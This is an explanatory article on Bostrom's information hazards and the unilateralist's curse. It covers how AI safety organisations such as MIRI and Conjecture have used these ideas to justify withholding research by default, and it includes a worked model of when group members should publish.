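# Information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and the case for withholding research by default

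## The two ideas and the policy they were used to defend

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act for everybody, because the member who most overestimates the value of the act decides. Both ideas come from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped develop both. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since used them to defend keeping findings private unless somebody makes a case for releasing them, a practice that is unusual in science.

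### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, restricted the term "information hazard" to true information. A false report that a poisonous drug is safe can also hurt people, but he set that problem aside. His definition includes findings that nobody has released yet, because the possibility of their spreading is enough to create a risk. A finding can be an information hazard even if publishing it would do more good than harm.

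The genomes of dangerous viruses are a simple example of an information hazard. Bostrom pointed out that the genetic sequences of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, while machines that synthesise DNA were getting better and easier to obtain. Someone who once needed a sample of the virus might one day need only the file and the right equipment. The same research also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observed in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the same information becomes more dangerous when a technique needed to exploit it becomes much cheaper.

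The AI cases that matter here look far more harmless. AI researchers distinguish alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, from capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. An alignment researcher studying how a neural network acquires its goals during training might happen to notice that part of the training is wasted, and that a small change gives the same performance for half the money. Nobody can use that fact directly to hurt anyone. But once she publishes it, every developer, including those who care least about safety, can train a stronger system on the same budget.

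Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* with such cases in mind. The policy's examples of presumptive hazards include code or a new technique that trains networks faster, and a theory that leads to such a technique. Another example is news that Conjecture is using an already published technique, because the news would draw attention to the technique. Conjecture also complained that people use "infohazard" both for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads. Bostrom's typology covers both, as well as much milder harms such as a spoiled film ending. The dispute over publishing AI research concerns collective disaster.

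In his paper setting out the typology, Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to ignore it, because information may be so beneficial that society underinvests in it even after accounting for the hazards. He closed by describing two opposed attitudes. Scholars could accept that some areas of knowledge deserve less encouragement than others and bring in outsiders to help decide which, or they could stay committed to free inquiry and accept the occasional damage. He did not choose between them, and he left the policy implications outside the paper's scope.

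### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a hypothetical case. A group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help somebody build a devastating biological weapon, but it could also help others develop defences against one. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

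Every scientist in the story may be acting for the common good. Each one estimates how much good or harm publication would do, and each estimate contains some error. Suppose publication would do more harm than good. Most of the scientists will probably see this. But some estimates will be too high and others too low, and in a large enough group someone is likely to overestimate the value of publication so much that it looks worthwhile. That person then publishes, even if everyone else holds back. This can happen even when the group's average estimate is excellent, because the highest estimate determines whether publication happens. Each additional scientist who knows the secret makes it more likely that at least one will overestimate the value of publication enough to publish.

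The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the object's value. Both curses can arise from random error alone, even when no one is reckless or biased.

The HIV story is persuasive partly because most readers side with the majority, but the argument does not show that the lone scientist was wrong. If publication would have done more good than harm, one willing scientist was enough to secure that benefit, and the group's timidity would have been the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues establish only that, over many situations of this kind, groups whose members each act on their own judgement will tend to go ahead with too many harmful acts.

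Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when any member of a group can carry out or block an act that affects everyone, whatever the others think. The power to block matters a good deal for publication policy. In a spoiler case, any one member can block an act, so the most pessimistic member decides and the group acts too rarely. A permanent member's veto in the United Nations Security Council has this structure. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation should be less ready to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can do this by pooling what they know, discounting their own estimates, or deferring to the group. A scientist who defers can leave the decision to a vote while still believing that publication is right.

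### Three publication policies

A research organisation that takes these ideas seriously has to turn them into rules for its own results. Three policies come up often.

Under publication by default, researchers release what they find unless there is a reason not to, as is traditional in most of science. Lewis and colleagues cite the United States government's 1985 position that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the protection of free research in Germany's Basic Law. Computer science has been especially open. Axios reported in *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that researchers in the field published by default even when a paper's findings might lead to harm, and that some experts had begun to question the habit.

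Default secrecy reverses the presumption in favor of publishing. Findings stay private unless someone explicitly decides to release them, and the person who wants to publish has to give a reason.

In group review, several people judge a finding, and a fixed rule turns their judgements into a decision on whether to release it. A recent example from biology is the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, developed for its own work. Researchers there answer a standard set of questions about each project. Most projects pass quickly, and the few that raise serious concern go to the organisation's leadership and an independent review body.

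Publication by default and default secrecy are rival answers to the question of which side bears the burden of proof. Group review is an answer to a different question, who decides, so it is not a moderate choice between the other two. An organisation needs to answer both questions, and it can combine the answers as it likes.

Some institutions have combined group judgement with a presumption for or against publication. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on them, while still presuming publication. Bostrom and colleagues mention this as a convention that may have helped against the curse. Conjecture's policy also used group judgement but presumed secrecy. Projects that might conceivably advance capabilities start out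 secret, and private information can be made public only if every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

A third combination shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a laboratory withholds everything by default but lets any researcher release a finding once she is convinced that there is a good enough reason. The burden of proof has shifted, so fewer findings will get out. But the unilateralist's curse remains, because the researcher who most overestimates a finding's benefits is the one who will release it. Default secrecy by itself means she needs a stronger reason to release the finding, but it still leaves the decision to her.

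The default matters most when no one really deliberates. Most research results are never debated as possible dangers, because the researchers are busy, nobody notices the possible misuse, or the reviewers split evenly and move on. The default then determines what happens to those results, however good the voting rule is.

### Why alignment researchers worried about their own work

It is easier to see why capabilities researchers would ask whether their results are dangerous than why people trying to make AI safe would withhold theirs.

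The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave the best-known answer when it announced its policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described the institute's aim as a clear theory of how to build powerful AI systems that people can point at a chosen task. Such a theory would have to explain how a system searches for good solutions and what makes it pursue one goal rather than another. Someone who understood that might also see how to build a system that searches better. If that understanding spread, AI capabilities could advance before anyone had finished making them safe. Soares and his colleagues thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was likely to cause a catastrophe.

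Soares used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate how differently alignment theory could affect capabilities research. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number. This keeps the error under control but doesn't make anything run faster. If alignment theory turns out to resemble interval arithmetic, Soares wrote, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment theory of that kind could open up new lines of capabilities research years after its publication, in areas its developers never considered.

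On this view, nobody can tell in advance which kind of theory they have. Soares therefore concluded that releases called for caution and delay, possibly for a very long time. Conjecture reached a similar view of its own projects, expecting that alignment work would sometimes produce insights into making AI more capable.

This argument relies on analogy and the general history of science. It shows that the danger is possible, but not how often an alignment result speeds up capabilities research, or by how much. Soares also granted that there is less reason to worry if existing methods are already close to AGI, because MIRI's theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research.

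### From a typology to company policy

The ideas and the policies appeared over about fifteen years. Bostrom's draft of *Information Hazards* (2009) contained the essentials of the typology he published in 2011. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas followed with a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), which already included the HIV story. *Social Epistemology* published the final article online in January 2016.

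MIRI announced its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in November 2018. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. OpenAI, then also a nonprofit, had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed MIRI's step, at least as an experiment others could learn from. Conjecture wrote down its rules in 2022 and published them, partly so that outsiders could hold it to them.

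By 2026 withholding had become an ordinary part of how a large AI company reports on its own systems. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from July 8, 2026 has a section on publication and redactions. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models online, with some passages removed to protect sensitive details, such as those about its training methods. The motives are harder to separate than in MIRI's case, because a training method may be an information hazard and is also something a company would like to keep from its competitors. Bostrom had warned in 2011 that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

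### Silence or a group decision

People who argue for caution often cite the typology and the curse together. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a guide to sharing biological information, list both as things a reader should know before starting. It is less clear what policy the two ideas support, as one exchange on an internet forum shows. It began with a post, *Informational Hazards and the Cost-Effectiveness of Open Discussion*, which started from Bostrom's typology and proposed that people discuss catastrophic risks in public but withhold dangerous technical details. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, strongly disagreed with this default, citing the curse and the fact that one can always release a secret later but can hardly make a published finding secret again. He still wanted people to take hazardous information to the few specialists and officials who could act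 on it, rather than stay silent.

The curse seems to support making the decision as a group. It arises because the most optimistic person can decide alone, and a majority vote prevents that even when the group votes to publish. If any single member could enforce silence, the most pessimistic member would decide instead, which is the spoiler case.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty, however. To consult a group about a dangerous finding, a researcher has to tell the group about it, which may be the very act in dispute. A scientist who cannot safely consult anyone can still try to imagine how the others would vote, or demand much stronger reasons before acting on her own judgement. In practice, both will often mean keeping quiet. The case for silence therefore depends heavily on how often researchers are in that position, and on what the world loses when they keep quiet about something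 harmless.

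## Sorting a finding by the harm it could do

Bostrom's typology is most useful for separating the different pieces of information in a finding. Suppose an alignment researcher stumbles on a way to halve the cost of training. She has working code and the idea behind it, which might fit in a sentence. She also knows that the saving is possible, and that her laboratory has been looking for wasted steps in training. She could publish any of these and withhold the rest, and each would help different people by a different amount.

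Bostrom classified information hazards by the form the information takes and, separately, by the kind of harm it does. Information in the same form can do different kinds of harm. A blueprint, for example, may strengthen a hostile army or only a rival manufacturer.

### Six forms of information

Bostrom called the forms "modes" of information transfer. The examples from AI research are imaginary.

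| Mode | Where the risk comes from | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific, detailed data | The code and settings for a cheaper training run |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | The remark that developers can skip most of the late training steps |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to something potent, even if it is already public | A laboratory's comment that one forgotten paper deserves another look |
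| Template hazard | A model that others can copy, such as a way of working | The way a successful laboratory organises its teams |
| Signaling hazard | What an act reveals about the person or group behind it | A run of papers that shows how far ahead a laboratory is |
| Evocation hazard | A manner of presentation that stirs up reactions a dry account would not | A dazzling demonstration that sets off a rush to copy it |

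The distinction between data and ideas matters because a capable reader can often work out the details from the idea alone. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He put the mere demonstration that something is possible in the same category, because one success makes it more likely that somebody else will try and succeed.

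Attention hazards are less intuitive, because they involve facts that anybody can already look up. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from and must work out which are worth trying. An expert who singles out a few does that work for them, so repeating public information isn't necessarily harmless.

Template, signaling and evocation hazards are less often a reason to withhold a research result. In Bostrom's example of a signaling hazard, serious academics may avoid an important subject that attracts crackpots because they do not want to be mistaken for one, and society loses the research. Secrecy would not solve that problem and might make it worse, since a subject with few respectable publications looks more like one for cranks.

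*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) adapted part of this scheme to machine learning. It added the "product hazard", software that somebody can use for harm as it stands. Data hazards, which here include trained models and code, help people with some technical skill. Attention hazards help people who had not realised that the technology could serve their purpose. The paper also points out that remedies can conflict. Researchers who avoid telling journalists that fraudsters could use voice cloning reduce the attention hazard, but public concern about voice cloning may be what prompts somebody to build defences.

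### Five harms that matter to a research organisation

Bostrom's classification by effect is much longer and covers hazards as varied as blackmail and collapsing insurance markets. Five of its types bear directly on research.

An enemy hazard arises when an enemy or potential enemy gains information and becomes a greater threat. Bostrom's discussion of military research gives a reason not to rely on secrecy. A country far ahead in weapons might be able to keep its secrets for only about one generation of technology. If it then develops new generations faster, its lead stays the same but both sides get more destructive weapons sooner, even if nobody publishes anything. A laboratory has a similar problem if it keeps a training trick private but uses it to build stronger models that others hurry to match.

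A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor gains information and so weakens one's position. This can happen without anyone intending harm, as in Bostrom's example of a job applicant who loses to somebody who knew more. A reviewer should record this harm separately because it falls on the laboratory and not necessarily on the world. People at a careful laboratory may object that the world is safer while careful people are ahead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considered the related argument that an unusually altruistic group might do better without less conscientious outsiders. He observed that most groups will probably think they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are.

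The worry about alignment research fits best under development hazards, which arise when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that turn out badly, regardless of who is competing with whom. For example, basic research on quantum theory laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. The typology also has an entry called "artificial intelligence hazard", which refers to the danger that a clever AI system itself poses. Knowledge of how to build such a system, such as a training trick, can count as a development hazard, like knowledge of any other dangerous technology.

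Bostrom admitted that the boundary between development and enemy hazards is vague, but the distinction still matters when deciding whom to tell. An enemy hazard suggests particular people to keep the information from. A development hazard may end in an accident at a respectable laboratory, so sharing only with such laboratories offers less protection.

A norm hazard is true information that could change shared expectations for the worse. Honest people prosper in a society with little corruption but get cheated in a very corrupt one, so learning how other people behave can push a society from the better state into the worse one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, raises a similar concern that competing developers may have more reason to behave irresponsibly if they share their test results. A company might, for example, cut its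 safety testing short after learning how close its rival is.

Information-burying is the most mundane of the five. Irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find, which is why lawyers sometimes answer a request for documents with far more paper than the other side can easily search. A group that puts every minor result online may bury the one safety result that other people needed. This hazard is a reason to select and label results better rather than publish everything, but it doesn't justify secrecy.

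### One training trick, piece by piece

An example with made-up figures shows how much the four parts of the researcher's secret differ. Suppose a rival developer has a list of forty changes that might cut its training bill. Testing each one costs $50,000, and a change that halved the bill would be worth $10 million. The rival thinks there is only a one in ten chance that at least one of the forty would work. Testing the whole list would cost $2 million for an expected gain of $1 million, so the rival doesn't test them.

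Now suppose the researcher publishes her code. The rival gets its $10 million almost at once, and so does every other developer with a similar training bill. This is a data hazard. The natural remedy is to publish a paper without the code, or to give the code only to a few people who will check the result, but this helps only if the code is hard to rewrite.

If she publishes the idea without the code, the rival only has to test one change, for $50,000, instead of forty, so withholding the code achieves very little. To prevent this, she has to leave out the idea or describe it too generally to be useful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends something like this for reports on dangerous models. It says developers should by default describe a model's training only in outline, and give more detail if it is absolutely necessary, particularly if a certain class of methods is causing the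 problem. Alignment researchers will often need that exception, because the effect of a training method is frequently what they are studying.

Suppose instead that she says in an interview only that her laboratory has halved its training costs. The rival now knows that a solution exists. If it is confident that the solution is on its list, it can expect to test about twenty candidates before finding it, at a cost of roughly $1 million for a gain of $10 million. The search was a bad investment before the interview and is now an excellent one. The laboratory can avoid this by not announcing the saving. That may disappoint its funders, but a paper on how networks acquire their goals probably doesn't need to mention training costs.

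The weakest disclosure reveals only that the laboratory is interested in a certain part of training, which an outsider might infer from a job advertisement. Suppose this points the rival to five of its forty candidates. Testing those five costs $250,000, which is worth paying if the chance that one of them works is at least 2.5 per cent. Before the hint, the rival would have put that chance at 1.25 per cent, an eighth of its one-in-ten estimate for all forty, so the hint only has to double it. This is an attention hazard, and Conjecture's policy treats some news of this kind as a presumptive hazard. The remedy is discretion about what the laboratory is working on, but this prevents researchers from discussing their questions with anyone outside.

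All these figures depend on what the rival already knows. If the rival found the trick last year, none of the four disclosures helps it, and secrecy only keeps the trick from everyone else.

### From a list of harms to a policy

A researcher cannot decide whether to publish a finding just by sorting it this way. Bostrom wrote that he had not tried to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Anyone would need to do that before taking a considered position on policy.

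Later authors have sometimes cited the paper for stronger claims than it makes. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses it to support the statement that some areas of research are too hazardous for anyone to pursue. Bostrom mentioned actively impeding some kinds of knowledge, but only as part of a response that he described without endorsing. *Principles* itself has a fairly open sharing policy, under which research organisations should make their work public as far as possible but should generally not publish the full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious, because others might copy and mistreat it.

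When an information hazard calls for a response, secrecy is only one of the options Bostrom listed. People can tolerate the risk or, in some cases, insure against it. They can also spend less on researching certain questions. If the danger comes from incomplete information, they can release the rest, and if it comes from the presentation, they can change the format. A laboratory that withheld every hazardous finding would handle these last two cases wrongly.

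Bostrom quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, when he remarked that restrictions on information have often served special interests. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz argued that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from access to deeper secrets, which makes it unsurprising that they see publication as a danger to national security. He thought a country would become militarily stronger by being open, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals were not.

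*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a forum post about the essay, explains how secrecy is supposed to do damage. Outside experts cannot point out a secret project's mistakes, so insiders tend to settle technical disputes by politics. Waste and corruption grow because nobody outside can see them. On this account, secrecy can work well in a short emergency, while people still have the habits of an open culture, but it works less well the longer it lasts.

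The evidence for this decay is thin. The post's author complained that Kantrowitz gave few examples, and wondered why private companies that routinely develop products in secret do not fail in the same way. A commenter named Greg added that the National Security Agency and many American defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without getting dramatically worse. Kantrowitz's argument still gives outsiders a good reason to want an independent check when a laboratory declares its own results too dangerous to publish, though it does not show that a secretive laboratory will deteriorate.

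Suppression can also attract the attention it is meant to prevent. Bostrom pointed out that someone who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Crawford and colleagues think more people have probably learned that the smallpox genome is public from attempts to suppress it than from ordinary searching. This is mostly a problem when the attempt at secrecy is late and public. A laboratory that never mentions its training trick doesn't draw attention in this way, so the objection is weaker against secrecy by default.

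Bostrom's paper ends with two opposed responses, neither of which amounts to default secrecy. One is free inquiry, which rules it out. The other is more cautious and relies on outsiders, because scholars are likely to favour their own fields. A laboratory whose staff decide privately which of their own results to withhold is therefore not following the cautious response, which is closer to a group decision, with a wider group than most laboratories would choose.

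Bostrom also suggested that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is a norm hazard, one of the categories in his own typology. The norms of seeking the truth and reporting it honestly are valuable and fragile, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may weaken them for everyone. If a laboratory sometimes calls an embarrassing result an information hazard, outsiders who suspect this will trust its published results less and be slower to believe it when it withholds something that really is dangerous.

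### The missing list of benefits

A catalogue of harms can push people towards silence even if its author never recommended it. Suppose a reviewer checks every finding against a form that lists twenty types of hazard and nothing in favour of publishing. When a finding is harmless, she wrongly ticks any given box one time in twenty. If her mistakes are independent, she has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, chance of ticking at least one box. With five boxes, the chance would be about 23 per cent. A laboratory that used the twenty-box form and withheld every finding with a tick would keep most of its harmless results secret, and adding more hazards to the form would lead it to withhold even more of them.

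The obvious fix is to list the benefits as well, which the forum post *Informational Hazards and the Cost-Effectiveness of Open Discussion* called "info-benefits". Crawford and colleagues supply part of that list by describing the harms of secrecy. People working on defences lack information they need. Dangerous work continues because nobody outside has heard of it. Workers who each see one step of a process cannot tell what the whole process makes, and talented people stay away from a field that looks empty. Crawford and colleagues had also seen conversations about biological risk stop once someone said "info hazard", even when the information was already available. A specialist replied that people in that field are often discreet for other reasons, such as political sensitivity.

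Bostrom's 2016 paper on AI comes closer to weighing benefits against harms, because it considers different kinds of openness separately. Openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals looks beneficial. Openness about source code and scientific results, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race to build advanced AI closer. A close race is dangerous because a developer that stops for, say, six months to make a finished system controllable may lose its lead to a less careful one.

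The same paper suggests why outside scrutiny might help safety more than performance. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do, but much less about whether it is safe. Wishful thinking about safety can therefore last longer, and outsiders are more likely to correct it.

Alignment research may already get too little of this kind of scrutiny. In a pilot study, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the confidence interval for the share that cite such a check runs up to about 28 per cent, and a single person did the coding. Even so, secrecy would make this weakness worse.

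Listing the benefits changes the assessment for the researcher with the training trick. Other researchers need to check her findings about how networks acquire their goals, and she may be able to publish them without revealing the trick. Sharing the trick would also let a university group run safety experiments it could not otherwise afford.

Defenders of the one-sided catalogue can fairly reply that openness already has plenty of advocates, while people easily overlook the harms. Bostrom began his paper by noting that people widely presume in favour of knowledge and rarely defend ignorance as a general policy. Scientific careers also reward openness. Lewis and colleagues remark that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish. Someone who has been rewarded for publishing throughout their career may need a list of harms to reach a balanced view.

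The reply is convincing for that reader, but not for all readers. One commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* thought people in their community might have catalogued the arguments against openness more fully than the arguments for it. The post's author admitted to understanding the case for openness less well than the case for secrecy. Reviewers at a laboratory with default secrecy are probably more like these readers than like the average professor. Their rules already place the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, and a list of harms without a list of benefits makes that burden harder to meet.

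### Weighing who gains

Lewis and colleagues offer a supplement that does consider both sides. They ask whether researchers can anticipate a hazard before doing the work, how much the information would help good and bad actors, and which form of disclosure would most disadvantage bad actors relative to good ones. They were writing about biology, where the bad actor is typically a terrorist or a hostile state. In AI, the worry is as often about careless or hurried people, so the questions need to cover them too.

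It is better to ask about hazards early because a late dispute over whether to publish a result draws attention to it. The researcher could not have foreseen her particular trick, but her group could have agreed before the project began what to do if somebody came across a way to make training much cheaper.

Lewis and colleagues give several rules of thumb for judging how much a finding would help someone do harm. They would call a finding highly dangerous only if it adds a lot to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to release. For the trick that halves training costs, that is probably the idea rather than the code. Information is also more hazardous when it can replace a resource that malicious people lack. The trick replaces money and hardware, so it would matter most to a reckless developer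 short of both.

The number and skill of potential misusers also matter. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easily discovered fact or will soon find it, so publishing it mainly helps everyone else. But when there are many unskilled misusers, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own. Only a small number of organisations can train the most powerful AI models, and they employ skilled people to look for this kind of saving, so secrecy may delay them only briefly.

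When the size of a hazard is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. Reviewers who applied this to every finding would bring back the bias of the one-sided checklist, since they can hardly ever be certain that a result is harmless. But Lewis and colleagues also note that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. Before withholding the trick for years, the laboratory should try to find out whether its rivals are already using it.

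If the researcher asks which disclosure favours good actors, she can also find options between silence and full publication. She could publish her work on goals, leave out the cost-saving trick, and offer it privately to a few safety groups with small budgets. Greg, the commenter on Kantrowitz, defended this approach under the name "differential disclosure". He expected it to lead to open publication in many cases, for instance where the bad actors already have the information or could not use it.

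Honest reviewers can still disagree widely about who gains. One may think rivals will find the trick within a month, while another thinks it could stay hidden for five years. If either can publish it alone, the unilateralist's curse applies.

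## Working out how strongly the curse applies

The unilateralist's curse is fairly weak when only two reviewers can publish a training trick. A simple model shows how quickly the curse grows as more people can publish the trick, and as its effects become harder to judge.

### The model

Suppose publishing a finding has a true value V, the sum of all its good and bad effects on everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine N people who know the finding and want to publish it only if V is positive. Each sees only V plus a random error, and publishes if that total is above zero.

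When V is negative, a person publishes by mistake only if her error is larger than the harm, which is −V. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One person then holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that a harmful finding gets out is

1 − F(−V)^N

In their main example, Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They set V at −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A person acting alone then releases the harmful finding 16 per cent of the time. With two people the chance is 29 per cent, with five it is 58 per cent, with ten 82 per cent and with twenty 97 per cent. (They say that four people are enough to pass 50 per cent, but four people give 49.9 per cent.)

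The size of the harm matters as much as the number of people. If the harm is twice a typical error, a group of five releases the finding 11 per cent of the time and a group of twenty 37 per cent. If it is three times a typical error, even a group of twenty releases it less than 3 per cent of the time. A group whose members act alone will therefore rarely publish something obviously disastrous. The danger comes from findings that are moderately harmful, or very harmful but hard to assess. If the harm stayed at that higher level but errors were three times as large, a group of five would again release the finding 58 per cent of the time.

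The same arrangement works very well for beneficial findings. When V is +1, a person acting alone wrongly withholds the finding 16 per cent of the time. With five people, the chance that nobody publishes is about one in ten thousand.

### Why good motives do not help

The same arithmetic explains the winner's curse. Suppose twenty companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates its value with an error like the ones above. The average estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.22, while the highest will be 1.87 too high on average. If every company bids what it thinks the field is worth, the winner will almost certainly pay too much. Adding bidders makes the average estimate more accurate but the highest one less accurate.

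Companies with better motives would overpay just as often, and good motives don't protect scientists either. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that all want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally significant minds. In difficult cases, each has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a plan would help. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one carries out a given harmful plan is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

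### Checking whether the model fits

Before using these numbers, somebody setting a publication policy should ask five questions about the finding:

- Do several people have it, or could they soon work it out?
- Can each of them release it alone?
- Is a release hard to undo?
- Are their errors at least partly independent?
- Do they want the same outcome?

A researcher can easily undercount the people who could release a piece of information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that secrecy was letting a security elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny. A list of everyone who had been told the secret would have left them out. In the same way, a researcher with a cheap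 training method should count people at other laboratories who are likely to find it. The decision to publish also matters less if such people exist, since publishing something a month before a rival would only makes it public a month earlier.

The number of people who can act alone may be much smaller than the number who know the information. If a laboratory has a review that its staff obey, fifty informed employees count as one decision-maker. But the curse can return at a higher level. Five laboratories with excellent internal reviews are still five decision-makers if each can publish without asking the others. Bostrom and colleagues note that when scientists defer to national laws, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

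A mistaken release does more harm when it can't be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could get rid of them. A published training method is similar, because developers who have read it will not forget it. The curse is milder when people can reverse a decision, but it still applies, because reversing it takes time and money and some damage may happen first.

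The chance of release depends heavily on how independent the researchers' errors are. If the five people in the main example all made exactly the same error, they would release the harmful finding only 16 per cent of the time, the same as one person. If half the variance of each error is shared, perhaps because the researchers trained together and read the same essays, the chance is about 41 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if their errors are independent. For twenty people it falls from 97 to about 65 per cent. But shared errors also limit the remedy, because a group with the same blind spot cannot correct it by voting. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly noted that if 90 per cent of a population take their opinions from one guru, an action the guru approves of looks like the will of the majority, though only one person has thought about it.

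People may also oppose publication because they want different things. If a company's managers oppose it because it would help a competitor, their opposition is little evidence that publication would harm the world. A researcher who deferred to them would be serving their interests rather than correcting her own error. Another commenter on the essay thought the curse was a stronger argument within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because its members mostly joined with similar ideas of the common good. Many alignment researchers come from that movement, so the model may fit them better than it fits most scientists, though it fits less well once they work for companies with products to sell.

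### When somebody else will catch the mistake

Even when the answer to all five questions is yes, society may already have a way to control the curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but asked where it matters in practice. He considered a researcher who screens possible drugs by computer and finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many competitors are doing similar screening, so the curse seems to apply. Armstrong thought the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because much of drug development is devoted to finding side effects. A market economy likewise depends on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless.

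Armstrong thought the curse matters most when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new. His example of weak regulation was leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and control pollution, so the product's designer should have taken much more care. Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories, though he explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

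His point about rare disasters fits the model well. There is little data on such events, so people rely on conflicting theories. Their errors are therefore large, and large errors can make a very harmful finding look worth publishing.

By Armstrong's test, the cheap training method deserves more care than the malaria molecule, because a developer could start using it the day it was published, without any trials. A paper suggesting a new way to check a model's goals is more typical. Other researchers would have to test the suggestion and build on it before anybody relied on it, so they would probably discover a mistake about its benefits. That testing does not help if the paper also contains an idea that makes models more capable.

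### How high to set the bar

Even if the researcher cannot safely tell anyone about her finding, or does not know who else has it, she can still correct for the curse. Her choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others probably judged the finding less favourably than she did. She should therefore ask what the finding is likely to be worth if she is the most optimistic person who has it. Sensible bidders in an auction reason the same way when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

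In practice, this means publishing only when her estimate exceeds some bar, T, which is higher than zero. Calculating T requires an assumption about how valuable findings usually are. Bostrom and colleagues assume that V itself follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that half of all findings are harmful. They also assume that everyone knows this and uses the same bar. In their 2013 working paper, the best bar is the T that maximises

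∫ V · P(V) · [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

P(V) is the probability density of a finding with value V. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people has an estimate above T. The integral therefore gives the average value of what the group publishes, counting an unpublished finding as zero.

One person acting alone needs no correction, so the bar is 0. The working paper gives a bar of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Solving the same formula for larger groups gives about 1.5 for ten and 1.8 for twenty. The last three columns of the table show the results for a harmful finding (V = −1) and a beneficial one (V = +1).

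| People | Bar | Harmful finding released, no bar | Harmful finding released, with bar | Beneficial finding released, with bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 50% | 9% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 6% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 97% | 4% | 99% |

If the researcher is one of four people and her estimate is 0.7, she should keep the finding to herself even though she thinks it is beneficial. If her estimate is 1.3, she should publish. The estimate she needs in order to publish rises slowly as the group grows and is always finite. Going from ten people to twenty adds only about 0.3, so she doesn't need to know the exact size of the group.

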